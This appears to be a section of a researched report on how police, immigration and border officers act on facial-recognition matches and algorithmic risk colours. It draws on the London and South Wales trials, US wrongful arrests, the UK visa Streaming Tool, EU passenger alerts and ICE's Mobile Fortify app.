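| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
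| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

The police objected to the findings, which *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) summarised as an 81% inaccuracy rate. That rate counts all unconfirmed matches as errors. Officers never checked the identities of the 16 people whose matches they rejected or the four people they lost track of, so the trials produced 14 matches known to be wrong, eight known to be right and 20 unknown.

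The officers acted on at least 14 of 30 false matches, or 47%, even if all 16 matches they rejected were false. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers accepted 25% of false matches labelled "same person". But the volunteers were giving a final answer, while the officers were deciding whether to ask someone for identification. An officer could sensibly do that without being convinced that the match was right.

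Officers followed the first seven alerts, only one of which was correct. They then rejected 16 of the remaining 35. At an early briefing, an officer had told the teams that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", but Fussey and Murray heard such claims less often towards the end. Unlike many soldiers, the officers could learn within minutes, from an identity check, whether the computer had been wrong. Their growing scepticism fits the theory that people adjust their trust when they learn the results, though the watchlists, locations and equipment also changed between trials.

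The similarity score would have been a useful guide to whether a match was correct. Fussey and Murray give the scores for the Soho and Romford trials, where officers made 17 stops. All six stops on scores of 0.61 or more found the right person, and nine of the 11 on lower scores found the wrong one. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented those nine mistakes but also excluded two correct matches. The numbers are small, and a good threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results, but they support the idea that a soldier who sees only a colour lacks useful information.

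Staff had to assemble each watchlist by hand from several databases, and two of the eight people whom the cameras identified correctly had outdated entries. One was no longer wanted, and officers let that person go, but the cameras flagged the same person again later that afternoon. The other said that the courts had already dealt with the listed offence. Officers found that this person was wanted for a lesser offence and made an arrest.

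### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray write that the trials had a "presumption to intervene", meaning that the working arrangements favoured a stop when there was doubt. Officers in the van sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the pictures, so that their colleagues wouldn't lose sight of the person. Each time, a colleague tried to stop the person, even if the officers in the van later rejected the match. At the last trial, the officers adopted a policy of stopping the person whenever those in the van disagreed about a match.

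Officers on the street also had handheld devices that received the alerts and showed other possible matches that scored below the threshold. They often stopped people after staff in the van had decided against it. They never used the devices to call off a stop that staff in the van had requested.

A second opinion protects people only if it can prevent a stop. Suppose two officers each accept 20% of false matches and judge independently. They will stop 4% of the people the computer has wrongly matched if both have to agree, but 36% if either can order a stop, compared with 20% for one officer working alone. The same arithmetic would apply to a checkpoint where a soldier can detain someone on a red result but needs permission to release them.

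In one of the Romford stops, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. They were responding to an alert on a handheld device, with a score of 0.56, which was later rejected in the van. An identity check confirmed that he was the wrong person. A researcher who saw the stop at close quarters described him as visibly distressed. The boy's appearance apparently did not make the officers doubt the match enough to wait, and the same seems true of the soldiers in the second-hand story of the 13-year-old girl in Hebron.

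Officers who acted despite doubts in the van sometimes got the right result. At the same Romford trial, street officers stopped someone whose match, also with a score of 0.56, had been rejected in the van, and found that the person was wanted. In Soho, an officer left the van and stopped a person while colleagues were concluding, wrongly, that the age difference ruled out a match.

Something other than too much trust in the computer may explain the presumption. Officers who stopped someone because the people in the van disagreed were following a policy. Those standing close to the cameras had only seconds before the person disappeared, and a short identity check harms someone much less than a night in a cell. Of the people officers stopped, eight were the right person and 14 were not, so by Douer and Meyer's rule the stops made sense if missing a correct match was more than 1.75 times as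 bad as briefly stopping the wrong person. That depends on what the person being sought had done and how officers carried out the stop.

Boredom may have added to the pressure. The second Stratford trial produced only one alert in ten hours, and when it came, the quiet van suddenly became busy. The officers accepted the match, which was wrong. One case can't show that the long wait affected their decision, but soldiers who rarely see a red result would face the same sudden change.

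The cameras also influenced stops when they produced no alert. Officers arrested eight people at the first Romford trial, but only two after a match by the van's cameras. In another case, an officer saw someone lower a hood to hide their face, checked the person with a handheld device and found that they were on the watchlist. Officers also searched people who seemed to avoid the cameras and arrested three of them for drug offences. A month earlier, police in Soho, a much busier place, reported no such stops, although campaigners dispute this. The difference suggests that officers' instructions and habits determined whether they treated avoiding a camera as suspicious.

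### Why officers in Wales rejected most alerts

South Wales Police tested live face recognition at about the same time, and its operators judged a much smaller share of alerts credible than London officers did. Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, combine observations from both forces. Over several days around the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, the Welsh system produced 2,632 alerts, and operators judged 78 (3%) credible. At the other events they judged 80 of 268 (30%) credible, compared with 26 of 42 (62%) for London officers.

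The Welsh operators at the final saw too many poor alerts to send officers after all of them. Many of the watchlist pictures came from foreign police forces or surveillance operations and were of low quality. One operator, frustrated by the lack of correct alerts, trusted the system less as the day went on, while colleagues in another van were making arrests. This looks like the cry-wolf effect, which we might have doubted from the London numbers. Disagreements between Welsh operators did not always end in a stop.

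Fussey and colleagues say that London officers tended to "cede discretion" to the algorithm. They also argue that "assisted" describes these systems better than "automated", because people choose the watchlist, set the threshold and decide whom to approach. Both points can be true, because an officer may be free to reject a match and still look at a stranger differently once the computer has flagged them as a possible suspect. In ordinary police work, by contrast, suspicion usually starts with something the officer has seen or remembered.

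Operators occasionally took the listed offence into account when deciding whether two pictures matched. A serious offence is a good reason to check a doubtful match, but it does not make the faces more alike. Welsh trainers also told operators to ignore the similarity score, yet operators often read high scores aloud, and in London a high score sometimes tipped the decision towards a stop. Using the score this way was probably sensible, because scores in Soho and Romford separated correct matches from incorrect ones well.

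In Leicester Square, officers stopped the wrong man after a face match. The radio and the tablets had failed, so the officer who saw the alert left the van and ran after him. Afterwards the officers noticed that the man on the watchlist had moles on his face, while the man they had stopped had none, and that the two men had different eye colours. These differences had been visible on the screen, but the officer had not had time to check for them.

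Urquhart and Miranda interviewed 26 frontline British officers for *Policing faces* (2021) and found many of them sceptical of live face recognition. An officer who is sceptical in an interview can still act on an alert during an operation, so observation is the better guide to behaviour.

### London's results in 2025 and 2026

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that cameras in London scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and gave ten false alerts. The deployments led to 962 arrests. If nearly all of those arrests began with an alert, about 99% of alerts identified the right person, compared with eight of the 22 that officers checked in the earlier trials.

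With one false alert per 300,000 faces, the example gate, which has 2,000 crossings and one wanted person a day, would produce a false match about once every 150 days. If the system still caught 95% of wanted people, more than 99% of reds would come from a correct match. Most reds would still be wrong, however, if two a day came from cancelled arrest orders left in the records, as in the earlier example.

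An army could not assume that its system would do as well as London's. London's watchlist holds about 17,000 people, and most of the pictures come from police custody, where officers control the pose and the light. The force typically sets its threshold at 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. At that setting the cameras will miss some wanted people, and the force cannot count them. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live face recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

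Officers stopped six of the ten people whom the London cameras wrongly flagged. They spoke to each for less than five minutes and arrested none. They did not stop the other four, perhaps because they spotted the error or were too busy. Six in ten is a high rate for acting on false matches, but officers who know that alerts are almost always right have good reason to check nearly every one.

Eight of the ten people were black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were black and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time. If 30% were black, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time.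 The force could settle much of the argument by publishing an estimate of the racial makeup of the people scanned.

The force defends the system mainly by citing arrests. It made more than 2,100 between the start of 2024 and April 2026, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the programme, told a reporter that the cameras had recognised a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. An officer on patrol could hardly have remembered 17,000 faces, so the cameras find people whom the police would otherwise miss. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, says that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Many may still have been under court orders that the police had a legitimate reason to check.

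Two other trials show how much the results depend on the place and the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned 470,000 people in six months and contributed to 173 arrests, with one false alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, also with one false match, but made no arrests directly from face recognition. The false match rates were almost the same, but the rail trial found far fewer wanted people. Police also said that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier, but crediting the cameras would require a comparison with similar areas.

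In one deployment, officers evidently took the reason for an alert into account when deciding how to respond. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes an hour and a half in Victoria, central London, in which the cameras flagged two men. Officers questioned one briefly and let him go because he was under court restrictions but not wanted for arrest. They handcuffed the other and took him away.

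### The case of Shaun Thompson

A false match can be unpleasant even without an arrest. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

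Brothers' faces are among the hardest to tell apart, which makes the original mistake understandable. But after the match, Thompson had to prove that he was not the wanted man and risked arrest if he refused to help, which is harder to defend. A stop that police describe as a quick check can therefore become a detention if the person doesn't cooperate, even though an innocent person may have good reason to object.

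Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court and lost on 21 April 2026. The judges found that the policy set clear enough limits on where the police could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist. The force adopted that policy in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson, and the judges did not decide whether the officers had treated him properly. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) says that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reports that the claimants were expected to appeal.

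The ruling establishes that the written rules were lawful. It offers no evidence about how carefully officers check a match before acting on it.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police mostly use face recognition after a crime, to search a database for faces like an unknown suspect's. In January 2025 a Washington Post investigation found that police regularly used a match as the only basis for an arrest, although the law requires probable cause and corroborating evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) reports that at least eight people were wrongly arrested.

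By 2026, there were 14 known cases of wrongful arrest after police relied on face matches. Yu and Wessler list them in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented some of those arrested. In many of the cases, the police missed or skipped a simple check.

| Person arrested | Date of arrest | What the police overlooked or did not check |
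|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | February 2019 | They did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results |
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | Whether she had been in the state where the crimes took place |
| Randal Quran Reid | November 2022 | Whether he could have been in the area |
| Porcha Woodruff | February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
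| Trevis Williams | April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | Whether she could have been in the area |

Detectives usually have days or weeks to look into a match, so time pressure can't explain these arrests as it might explain a mistake in Leicester Square. Some officers may have trusted the software too much. Others may have wanted to close a case, or thought a witness had confirmed the result.

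A witness often can't independently confirm a face match. In at least seven cases, police put the person chosen by the software into a set of photographs and asked a witness to pick out the culprit. The software had searched a large database for a face like the culprit's, while the other people in the set looked less like the culprit. A witness with an accurate memory might therefore pick the wrong person for the same reason the software did. Checking a phone record or an alibi is more useful, because a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have been at the scene.

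The case of Kimberlee Williams, which became public in April 2026, is the closest to a checkpoint. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the culprit to an email list for police and private investigators. A recipient ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

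The uncertainty of the match was lost as Williams's name passed from one office to the next. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the earlier case. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked alike. They did not check where Williams had been, although she had location-tagged social media posts from Oklahoma, or follow up another name that appeared on a fraudulent cheque. They then applied for arrest warrants without telling the court about the face match.

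On 23 June 2021 Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards at the entrance checked her identity, found the warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jail.

The guards had identified her correctly, and the warrants were real. A false match in Maryland had led to a record error in Oklahoma, which no check at the gate could reveal. The guards could not have known that the case began with face recognition. The Daily Record (2026) quotes Mitha Nandagopalan of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, as saying that officers who leave face recognition out of a warrant application are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". A soldier who sees a red label based on an old face match would be in the same position as the guards.

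These cases are good evidence of how a wrong match can lead to an arrest, but they don't show how often it happens. Nobody has published the number of American searches, the number that led to arrests or the number of matches that detectives checked and dropped. When a detective rejects a false match, there is no court case for a journalist to find. Fourteen wrongful arrests would be 7% of 200 arrests but only 0.007% of 200,000. The true number could also be much higher than 14, because police don't always disclose that they used the software, and defendants can't challenge its use if they never learn of it.

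Detroit police may no longer request a warrant on the strength of a face match and a photo lineup alone, and Indiana has passed a similar law. Such a rule forces detectives to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face. It would be harder to apply at a checkpoint, where a soldier may have no evidence about a stranger except an identity card and the record itself.

### Colours and risk levels

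South Wales Police used the labels closest to those that soldiers see. Each alert included a colour showing why the person was on the watchlist, such as pink for someone with a warrant and amber for a suspect. Red meant that the person might be dangerous. Fussey and colleagues saw operators become worried during the Champions League deployment when they couldn't find a person marked red.

The colour evidently affected how urgent the operators thought an alert was, as the force had intended. The study doesn't report whether they accepted more matches when the colour was red. If they did, they might have been right to check more carefully for a dangerous person, or they might have mistaken a warning about the wanted man for evidence that the person on camera was him. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking operators how likely each match was to be correct, then whether they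 would stop the person.

A risk level is harder to check than a face match because it is a prediction. Officers can discover a false match within minutes by checking an identity document. Spain's VioGén system grades the danger to victims of domestic violence, and officers can change the level it calculates. If the police protect a woman rated at high risk and she is not attacked, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

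A low rate of changes to risk ratings doesn't prove automation bias, because officers who agree with a good system will also change few of its ratings.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings wrong at the start | 90 | 400 |
| Wrong ratings that officers corrected | 75 | 60 |
| Correct ratings that officers made wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Ratings wrong at the end | 20 | 360 |

Both regions have a change rate of 8%, but officers in the first caught most of the errors, while those in the second missed 340. An auditor could tell the regions apart by asking experienced officers to rate a sample of the same cases without seeing the computer's answer. Their ratings would not be perfect, but if they often disagreed with the computer, that would show the officers on duty had been accepting risk levels their colleagues would not have chosen.

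An officer who lowers the computer's risk rating may be held responsible if the victim is then attacked, while one who raises it mainly creates more work for the police. If officers mostly raise ratings, the computer may be underestimating danger, officers may be protecting themselves, or both may be true. If the rules make it easier to raise a rating than to lower it, that will also partly explain the pattern.

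Officers can also change a result without leaving an override in the records. Where the computer calculates a risk level from an officer's answers to a questionnaire, an officer who thinks the level is too low can go back and change an answer. The final record will then show that the officer and the computer agreed, and an auditor would have to compare it with earlier versions of the questionnaire to find the disagreement. Soldiers have similar options if they can scan a face again, type in a different identity number or wave someone through before the colour appears. Even a complete log of colours and detentions could then miss some of the times they used their own judgement.

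## Border and immigration officers: colour ratings, passenger alerts and phone scans

From 2015 to 2020, British visa officers worked with green, amber and red ratings, and government inspectors published how many visas the officers granted under each colour. No similar figures appear to exist for military checkpoints. A visa officer works at a desk and decides whether someone can travel, rather than whether to arrest them. But like a soldier, the officer has a queue to clear and supervisors to answer to, and knows the colour before deciding.

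### What officers did with red applications

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, rated visa applications with a program called the Streaming Tool. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), by the then independent chief inspector of borders, describes a series of yes/no questions that led to a rating of low, medium or high risk. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) says the program was by then adding up scores for nationality, age, reason for travel and immigration offences by similar applicants. A red rating meant that an application needed a closer look and was more likely to fail, but it did not require refusal.

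Croydon, in south London, was one of the main decision centres. These are its results for visitor visas in January and February 2017, with the number of decisions managers expected from each officer.

| Colour | Applications | Granted | Refused | Expected decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 25 |

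Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. That doesn't show that the colour caused the refusals. The program was designed to pick out applications with more problems, so if it worked at all, officers who never saw the colour would also have refused red applications more often.

The colour also changed what officers did before they decided. They made extra checks on amber and red applications, such as calling the applicant's employer or interviewing the person inviting them. If the employer has never heard of the applicant, the refusal is justified, but the red rating prompted the call. Confirmation bias, by contrast, means looking for evidence that fits what one already believes and giving too little weight to the rest. An officer with this bias might treat a gap in a bank statement as an oversight in a green application and as a sign of deceit in a red one.

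As an invented example, suppose that officers who couldn't see the colour and made only the ordinary checks would have refused 35% of people rated red. The extra checks might have raised this to 45%, and suspicion created by the colour might have added the remaining six points. The published 51% fits many other breakdowns equally well, including some in which suspicion added nothing.

The Home Office could have measured the effect by hiding the colour from a random half of its officers. It could also have compared applications that scored just above and just below the boundary between two colours, much as Albright did with bail decisions in Kentucky. It had another chance in Croydon, when someone temporarily deleted one of the program's questions and accidentally caused some applications that would normally have been green to come out amber. These applicants were no riskier, so a rise in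 refusals among them would have shown the combined effect of the amber label and the extra checks. Bolt mentions the episode only because it made more work for the staff.

Officers often granted applications rated red, so they were not simply doing what the colour suggested. They granted almost half of the red visitor applications. Among applications to settle in Britain, they granted 72.2% of the reds and 62.5% of the ambers, although Bolt doesn't give the number of cases, which may have been small. In August 2019, managers in Croydon told Bolt that officers were granting 55% of red visitor applications from Africa, and Bolt watched one officer approve two linked red applications after looking at the evidence. An internal review of Indian applications in September 2018 found that officers had granted 65% of the reds, and concluded that the rating criteria "could be tighter".

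Soldiers whose red means "arrest" have less room to disagree.

### Easier to agree than to disagree

Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when nobody had found anything against the applicant. They did not need approval for decisions that matched the colour. Under the rules, "green cases should normally fall to be issued" and refusals should be minimal.

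A second opinion can catch mistakes, but decisions got one mainly when the officer disagreed with the program. An officer unsure about a red-rated application could refuse it alone but needed a manager's agreement to grant it. Under the checks that Bolt described in 2017, an officer who refused every red application and granted every green one without reading any of them would not have triggered a mandatory review.

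The reviews also took up managers' time. In the first two months of 2017, Croydon's officers granted about 3,100 applications rated red and refused about 500 rated green. Five managers had to check these decisions, roughly 18 each per working day, on top of their other duties. Officers who could see how busy the managers were had another reason to follow the colour rating.

Bolt worried most about the green-rated applications. An officer making 75 decisions in a working day of about seven hours has less than six minutes for each. In Istanbul in the autumn of 2016, officers averaged 137 decisions a day, which left just over three minutes each, though some staff may have worked longer days. Officers also had instructions not to keep copies of an applicant's documents after granting a green-rated application, so inspectors could not later check them for anything the officer had missed.

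By 2019, officers in Croydon were granting 99.5% of visitor applications from Africa that were rated green. Bolt was satisfied that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that they assessed every green one on its merits. The high rate could mean that the program was very good at identifying honest visitors or that officers had stopped reading the green applications. Managers could have tested this by planting faulty applications among them.

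The Home Office rejected the criticism, saying that the colour did not determine an officer's decision because officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules. It also said that a new system of checks, introduced in April 2017, included a daily random sample that would cover green-rated applications that had been granted. This was an improvement, because a random sample can catch wrong decisions that match the colour rating. But it depended on having enough managers, and Bolt later found that the Home Office had authorised "light touch" reviews because of shortages.

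Managers told Bolt's inspectors that the colour was only an indicator of risk. But when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the colour to justify them.

At all four centres that inspectors visited in 2019, some staff also worried that colleagues relied on the program too much and were losing the skill to judge risk for themselves. High staff turnover made this worse. New officers in Croydon started on green-rated cases, so they could learn in their first weeks that the colour was nearly always right.

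### The case that never reached court

In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the program in court with the support of Foxglove, a technology and rights campaign group. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), written by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of the claimants' barristers, sets out the argument. The claimants said that scoring people by nationality was unlawful race discrimination and that the colours encouraged confirmation bias. They also argued that the program created a feedback loop, in which refusals of people from one country became grounds for rating later applicants from that country as risky.

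Such a loop can make two countries with the same rate of rule-breaking look different. Suppose each country sends 1,000 applications, of which 100 break the rules. Officers check the first country's applications lightly and catch 30, but they check the second country's thoroughly, because the program rates it as risky, and catch 80. The refusal rates are 3% and 8%, so a program that learns from refusals will rate the second country as almost three times as risky as the first.

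The strength of the loop depended on what data went into the scores. Bolt mentions breaches of visa conditions by people already in Britain. Refusing more people doesn't raise those figures and could lower them, because someone who is refused a visa can't overstay it. The Home Office said that nationality was one of several objective criteria, used in combination, and that ministers had lawfully authorised extra scrutiny of certain nationalities. It would not publish the details, arguing that dishonest applicants would exploit them.

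The government dropped the program in August 2020, before a hearing. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, but no judge ruled on whether the colours had biased anyone. According to Computer Weekly, the government's lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean the minister "accepts the allegations". The Home Office told the BBC that it did not accept Foxglove's description of the program as "speedy boarding for white people".

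### After the colours went

The replacement sorted visitor applications into "complex" and "non-complex". An application was non-complex if it met at least three of four conditions, such as a stay of less than a month or a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's yearly income. The label determined which grade of officer handled the case. A junior officer who doubted a non-complex application could pass it to a more senior one. This is an easier way to question a label than asking for permission to overrule it.

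Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, quotes a manager comparing the two systems: "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue." This is not literally true, because officers had granted about half the applications rated red. If read as a recollection of how staff thought about the colours, it is evidence against the Home Office's earlier denial, although it comes from one person who was praising the new system at the time.

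Neal, Bolt's successor as chief inspector, found less evidence that the new labels influenced decisions. Officers said they didn't look at the label when judging an application, and inspectors who watched them work saw nothing to contradict this. In 81 of 100 sampled cases, the inspectors found no evidence that the label had affected the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the label into account, which staff said was a standard phrase they were expected to use. Case notes are a weak test, though, because an officer who was swayed by a label without noticing would not have recorded it.

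Some officers distrusted the labels because of mistakes in the data. The clerks who entered the applications had targets of 50 a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one said they were not reading the information but "just looking for trigger words". An officer who kept having to correct the results had "no faith" in them. These officers could see the errors because they had the full application.

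Removing the colours did not stop staff from making their own labels. In one centre, staff noticed that officers often reclassified non-complex applications from certain visa offices as complex, so they began ignoring the non-complex label for everyone who applied at those offices. In another case, first-time travellers from Africa had to go to a senior caseworker, although the official rules didn't require it. If a checkpoint no longer showed colours, soldiers might similarly begin stopping everyone from a particular village, and nobody would have a record of the rule.

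Neal also found that extra checks on visa applicants of one nationality were applied unevenly. The policy called for the checks before an officer made a decision, but managers thought this made too much work, so they let officers look at the case first. The checks then went ahead only if the officer wanted to grant the visa. They could therefore turn a grant into a refusal, but could not correct a mistaken refusal.

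The extra checks could be very useful when staff did carry them out. In one week, staff in Croydon found between 80 and 100 forged documents, many more than before, by checking applications that the new system had sent them. The label determined which applications staff checked, but the forged documents were evidence independent of the label.

### Accept or reject

Another Home Office program, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends what immigration staff should do next about people already in Britain. It applies rules to the records and lists the cases in order of priority. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation.

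Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Staff have to give a reason only when they reject the program's recommendation, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this design pushes busy officials towards accepting whatever the program recommends.

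If explaining a rejection takes two minutes, an official who handles 60 recommendations a day and rejects a quarter of them will spend half an hour a day on explanations. An official who is confident that a recommendation is wrong will probably still explain the rejection, but one who is only uneasy may accept the recommendation to avoid the extra work. A second look would be most valuable in those uneasy cases.

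Designers can use staff's reasons to find the rules that produce bad recommendations. The Home Office could keep that benefit and remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason whether staff accept or reject a recommendation. The difference in time limits is harder to defend. A mistaken acceptance can lead to action against somebody, so staff need at least as long to undo it as to undo a mistaken rejection.

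The Home Office told the data protection regulator that staff are "encouraged to reject" unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, according to ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). Accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action until the official enters it in the main casework system. This extra step gives the official another chance to stop, though an official who has already accepted the recommendation may treat the step as a formality.

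The two sides also disagree about what the program recommends. The Home Office says it only suggests which case to work on and plays no part in deciding whether to grant bail or remove someone. Privacy International says the training materials mention bail conditions and deportations. The regulator accepted the Home Office's account, but it was ruling on whether the government could keep parts of the documents secret and did not investigate how staff behave.

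In August 2025 Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint about this program and another that reviews electronic tagging. The group alleged that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, as Computer Weekly reports. The documents support the claim about the design, but neither side has given figures for how often caseworkers reject a recommendation, so the effect on their decisions is unknown.

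Errors in immigration records are a known danger. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office records gave people the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

### Passenger alerts in the European Union

Officials who review airline passenger data in the EU discard most of the matches their computers flag. Airlines send booking details to a police or security unit in each country, and the unit checks them against databases of wanted people and against patterns that may suggest terrorism or serious crime. An official has to review every match before the unit passes it on.

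The European Commission's 2020 review of the system found that the computers had flagged 0.59% of all passengers in 2019 and that the units had passed on 0.11% of all passengers to the police or other authorities. In a 2022 ruling on the system (case C-817/19), the EU Court of Justice said that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches.

These figures are the best evidence from any setting so far that people routinely set aside a machine's alerts, but most of those alerts were wrong. The Court's figure implies that about one passenger alert in six was right, roughly half the rate at the invented gate, where 32% of reds are right. Reviewers who see so many wrong alerts soon learn to expect them. Booking data produces many false matches because many travellers share a name with somebody on a list.

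The figures don't show how good the reviewers' judgement was, because a reviewer who threw out five alerts in six at random would produce the same totals. Nobody has published how many dangerous passengers the reviewers wrongly cleared, or how many of the 110 they passed on were innocent.

Reviewers of passenger alerts work in very different conditions from soldiers at a checkpoint. Airlines send the data one to two days before departure and again when the flight closes, so a reviewer often has hours to compare a date of birth or consult another database. The passenger isn't present and doesn't know about the alert. To discard it, the reviewer closes a file, which is easier than letting a person walk away who has just been flagged as dangerous. The reviewer's job is to check alerts, while a soldier has to guard the gate and may be afraid of the traveller.

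A checkpoint could copy part of this by sending reds to a reviewer elsewhere who can see the original order and has the authority to cancel the alert. The traveller would have to wait, as Palestinians did when soldiers checked by telephone. With three reds a day, as in the example, a reviewer could spend half an hour on each. A gate that produced hundreds a day would need many reviewers or much quicker reviews.

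The EU has designed a similar division of labour for ETIAS, its new travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. The system automatically approves applications that produce no match, and national officials decide the rest, normally within four days. In 2025 the EU scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026, followed by a transition period of at least six months. By early December 2026 the system could have produced at most a few weeks of decisions, far too few to show whether officials treat a match as a reason to investigate or to refuse.

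### Mobile Fortify

American immigration agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that is much closer to Blue Wolf. It lets an agent photograph someone in the street and search for the face in government databases, which include photographs border officers took of travellers entering the country. The technology news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using it.

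Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said later that year that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an agent could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration and was relaying what officials had said, so this is weaker evidence than a written instruction. His account also doesn't show how often agents ignore such evidence.

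Agents who followed that rule would be obeying their agency, whatever they thought of the app. The rule would also remove the best protection against errors in the records. Suppose the app correctly identifies a woman who entered on a student visa in 2010 and became a citizen in 2022, but finds only her visa record. Only her citizenship papers could reveal the error at the scene.

The app can also misidentify people. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony that an agent had twice scanned the face of a woman detained in a raid in Oregon, and that the app had returned two different names, both incorrect. She was apparently in custody before the scans, so the app did not cause her detention. Because the names differed, the agent could tell that at least one match was false, which a single scan would not have revealed.

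Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government that month over its immigration operations, and said in their complaint that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. Nobody outside the government knows how many of those searches returned the wrong person. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per 1,000 searches, about 100 would have. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, has defended the app as lawful and says it uses a high matching threshold. A high threshold reduces false matches but does not correct outdated records, such as a citizen's record that still shows an old visa.

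## Who answers for a detention that began with a label

Most of the people who contribute to a wrongful detention never meet the person detained. In an invented case, a security agency flags a man for arrest in 2022, questions him, loses interest and leaves the flag in his record. A year later, a soldier at a turnstile is matching faces to identity numbers and mistakenly attaches the flagged man's number to a photograph of a plasterer standing behind the flagged man. In 2026 the plasterer reaches another checkpoint at dusk. The camera takes a poor picture, the software matches it to the stored photograph by a narrow margin, and the screen turns red. The soldier there locks the turnstile and phones for someone to collect him. The officer who answers reads the flag and sends a vehicle. Five hours later, someone reads the plasterer's identity card and sees that he is not the flagged man.

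| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Agency official | The agency had finished with the flagged man | Deleted the flag or given it an expiry date |
| Soldier who paired the face | Several people were at the turnstile | Compared the card with the person before saving |
| Supplier, and the army office that accepted its threshold | How often narrow matches are wrong | Set a stricter threshold or displayed the score |
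| Commander who wrote the procedure | Soldiers no longer asked for cards | Required a card check before any detention |
| Officer on the phone | The date of the flag, perhaps the reason | Asked for the card number or called the agency |
| Soldier at the gate | The colour and the man's protests | Read the card |

Everyone in the table could have prevented the detention, so each can truthfully say that the others could have too. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It doesn't make everyone equally to blame. The soldier could have read the card in seconds, while the supplier may have tested the software honestly and left the army to choose the threshold.

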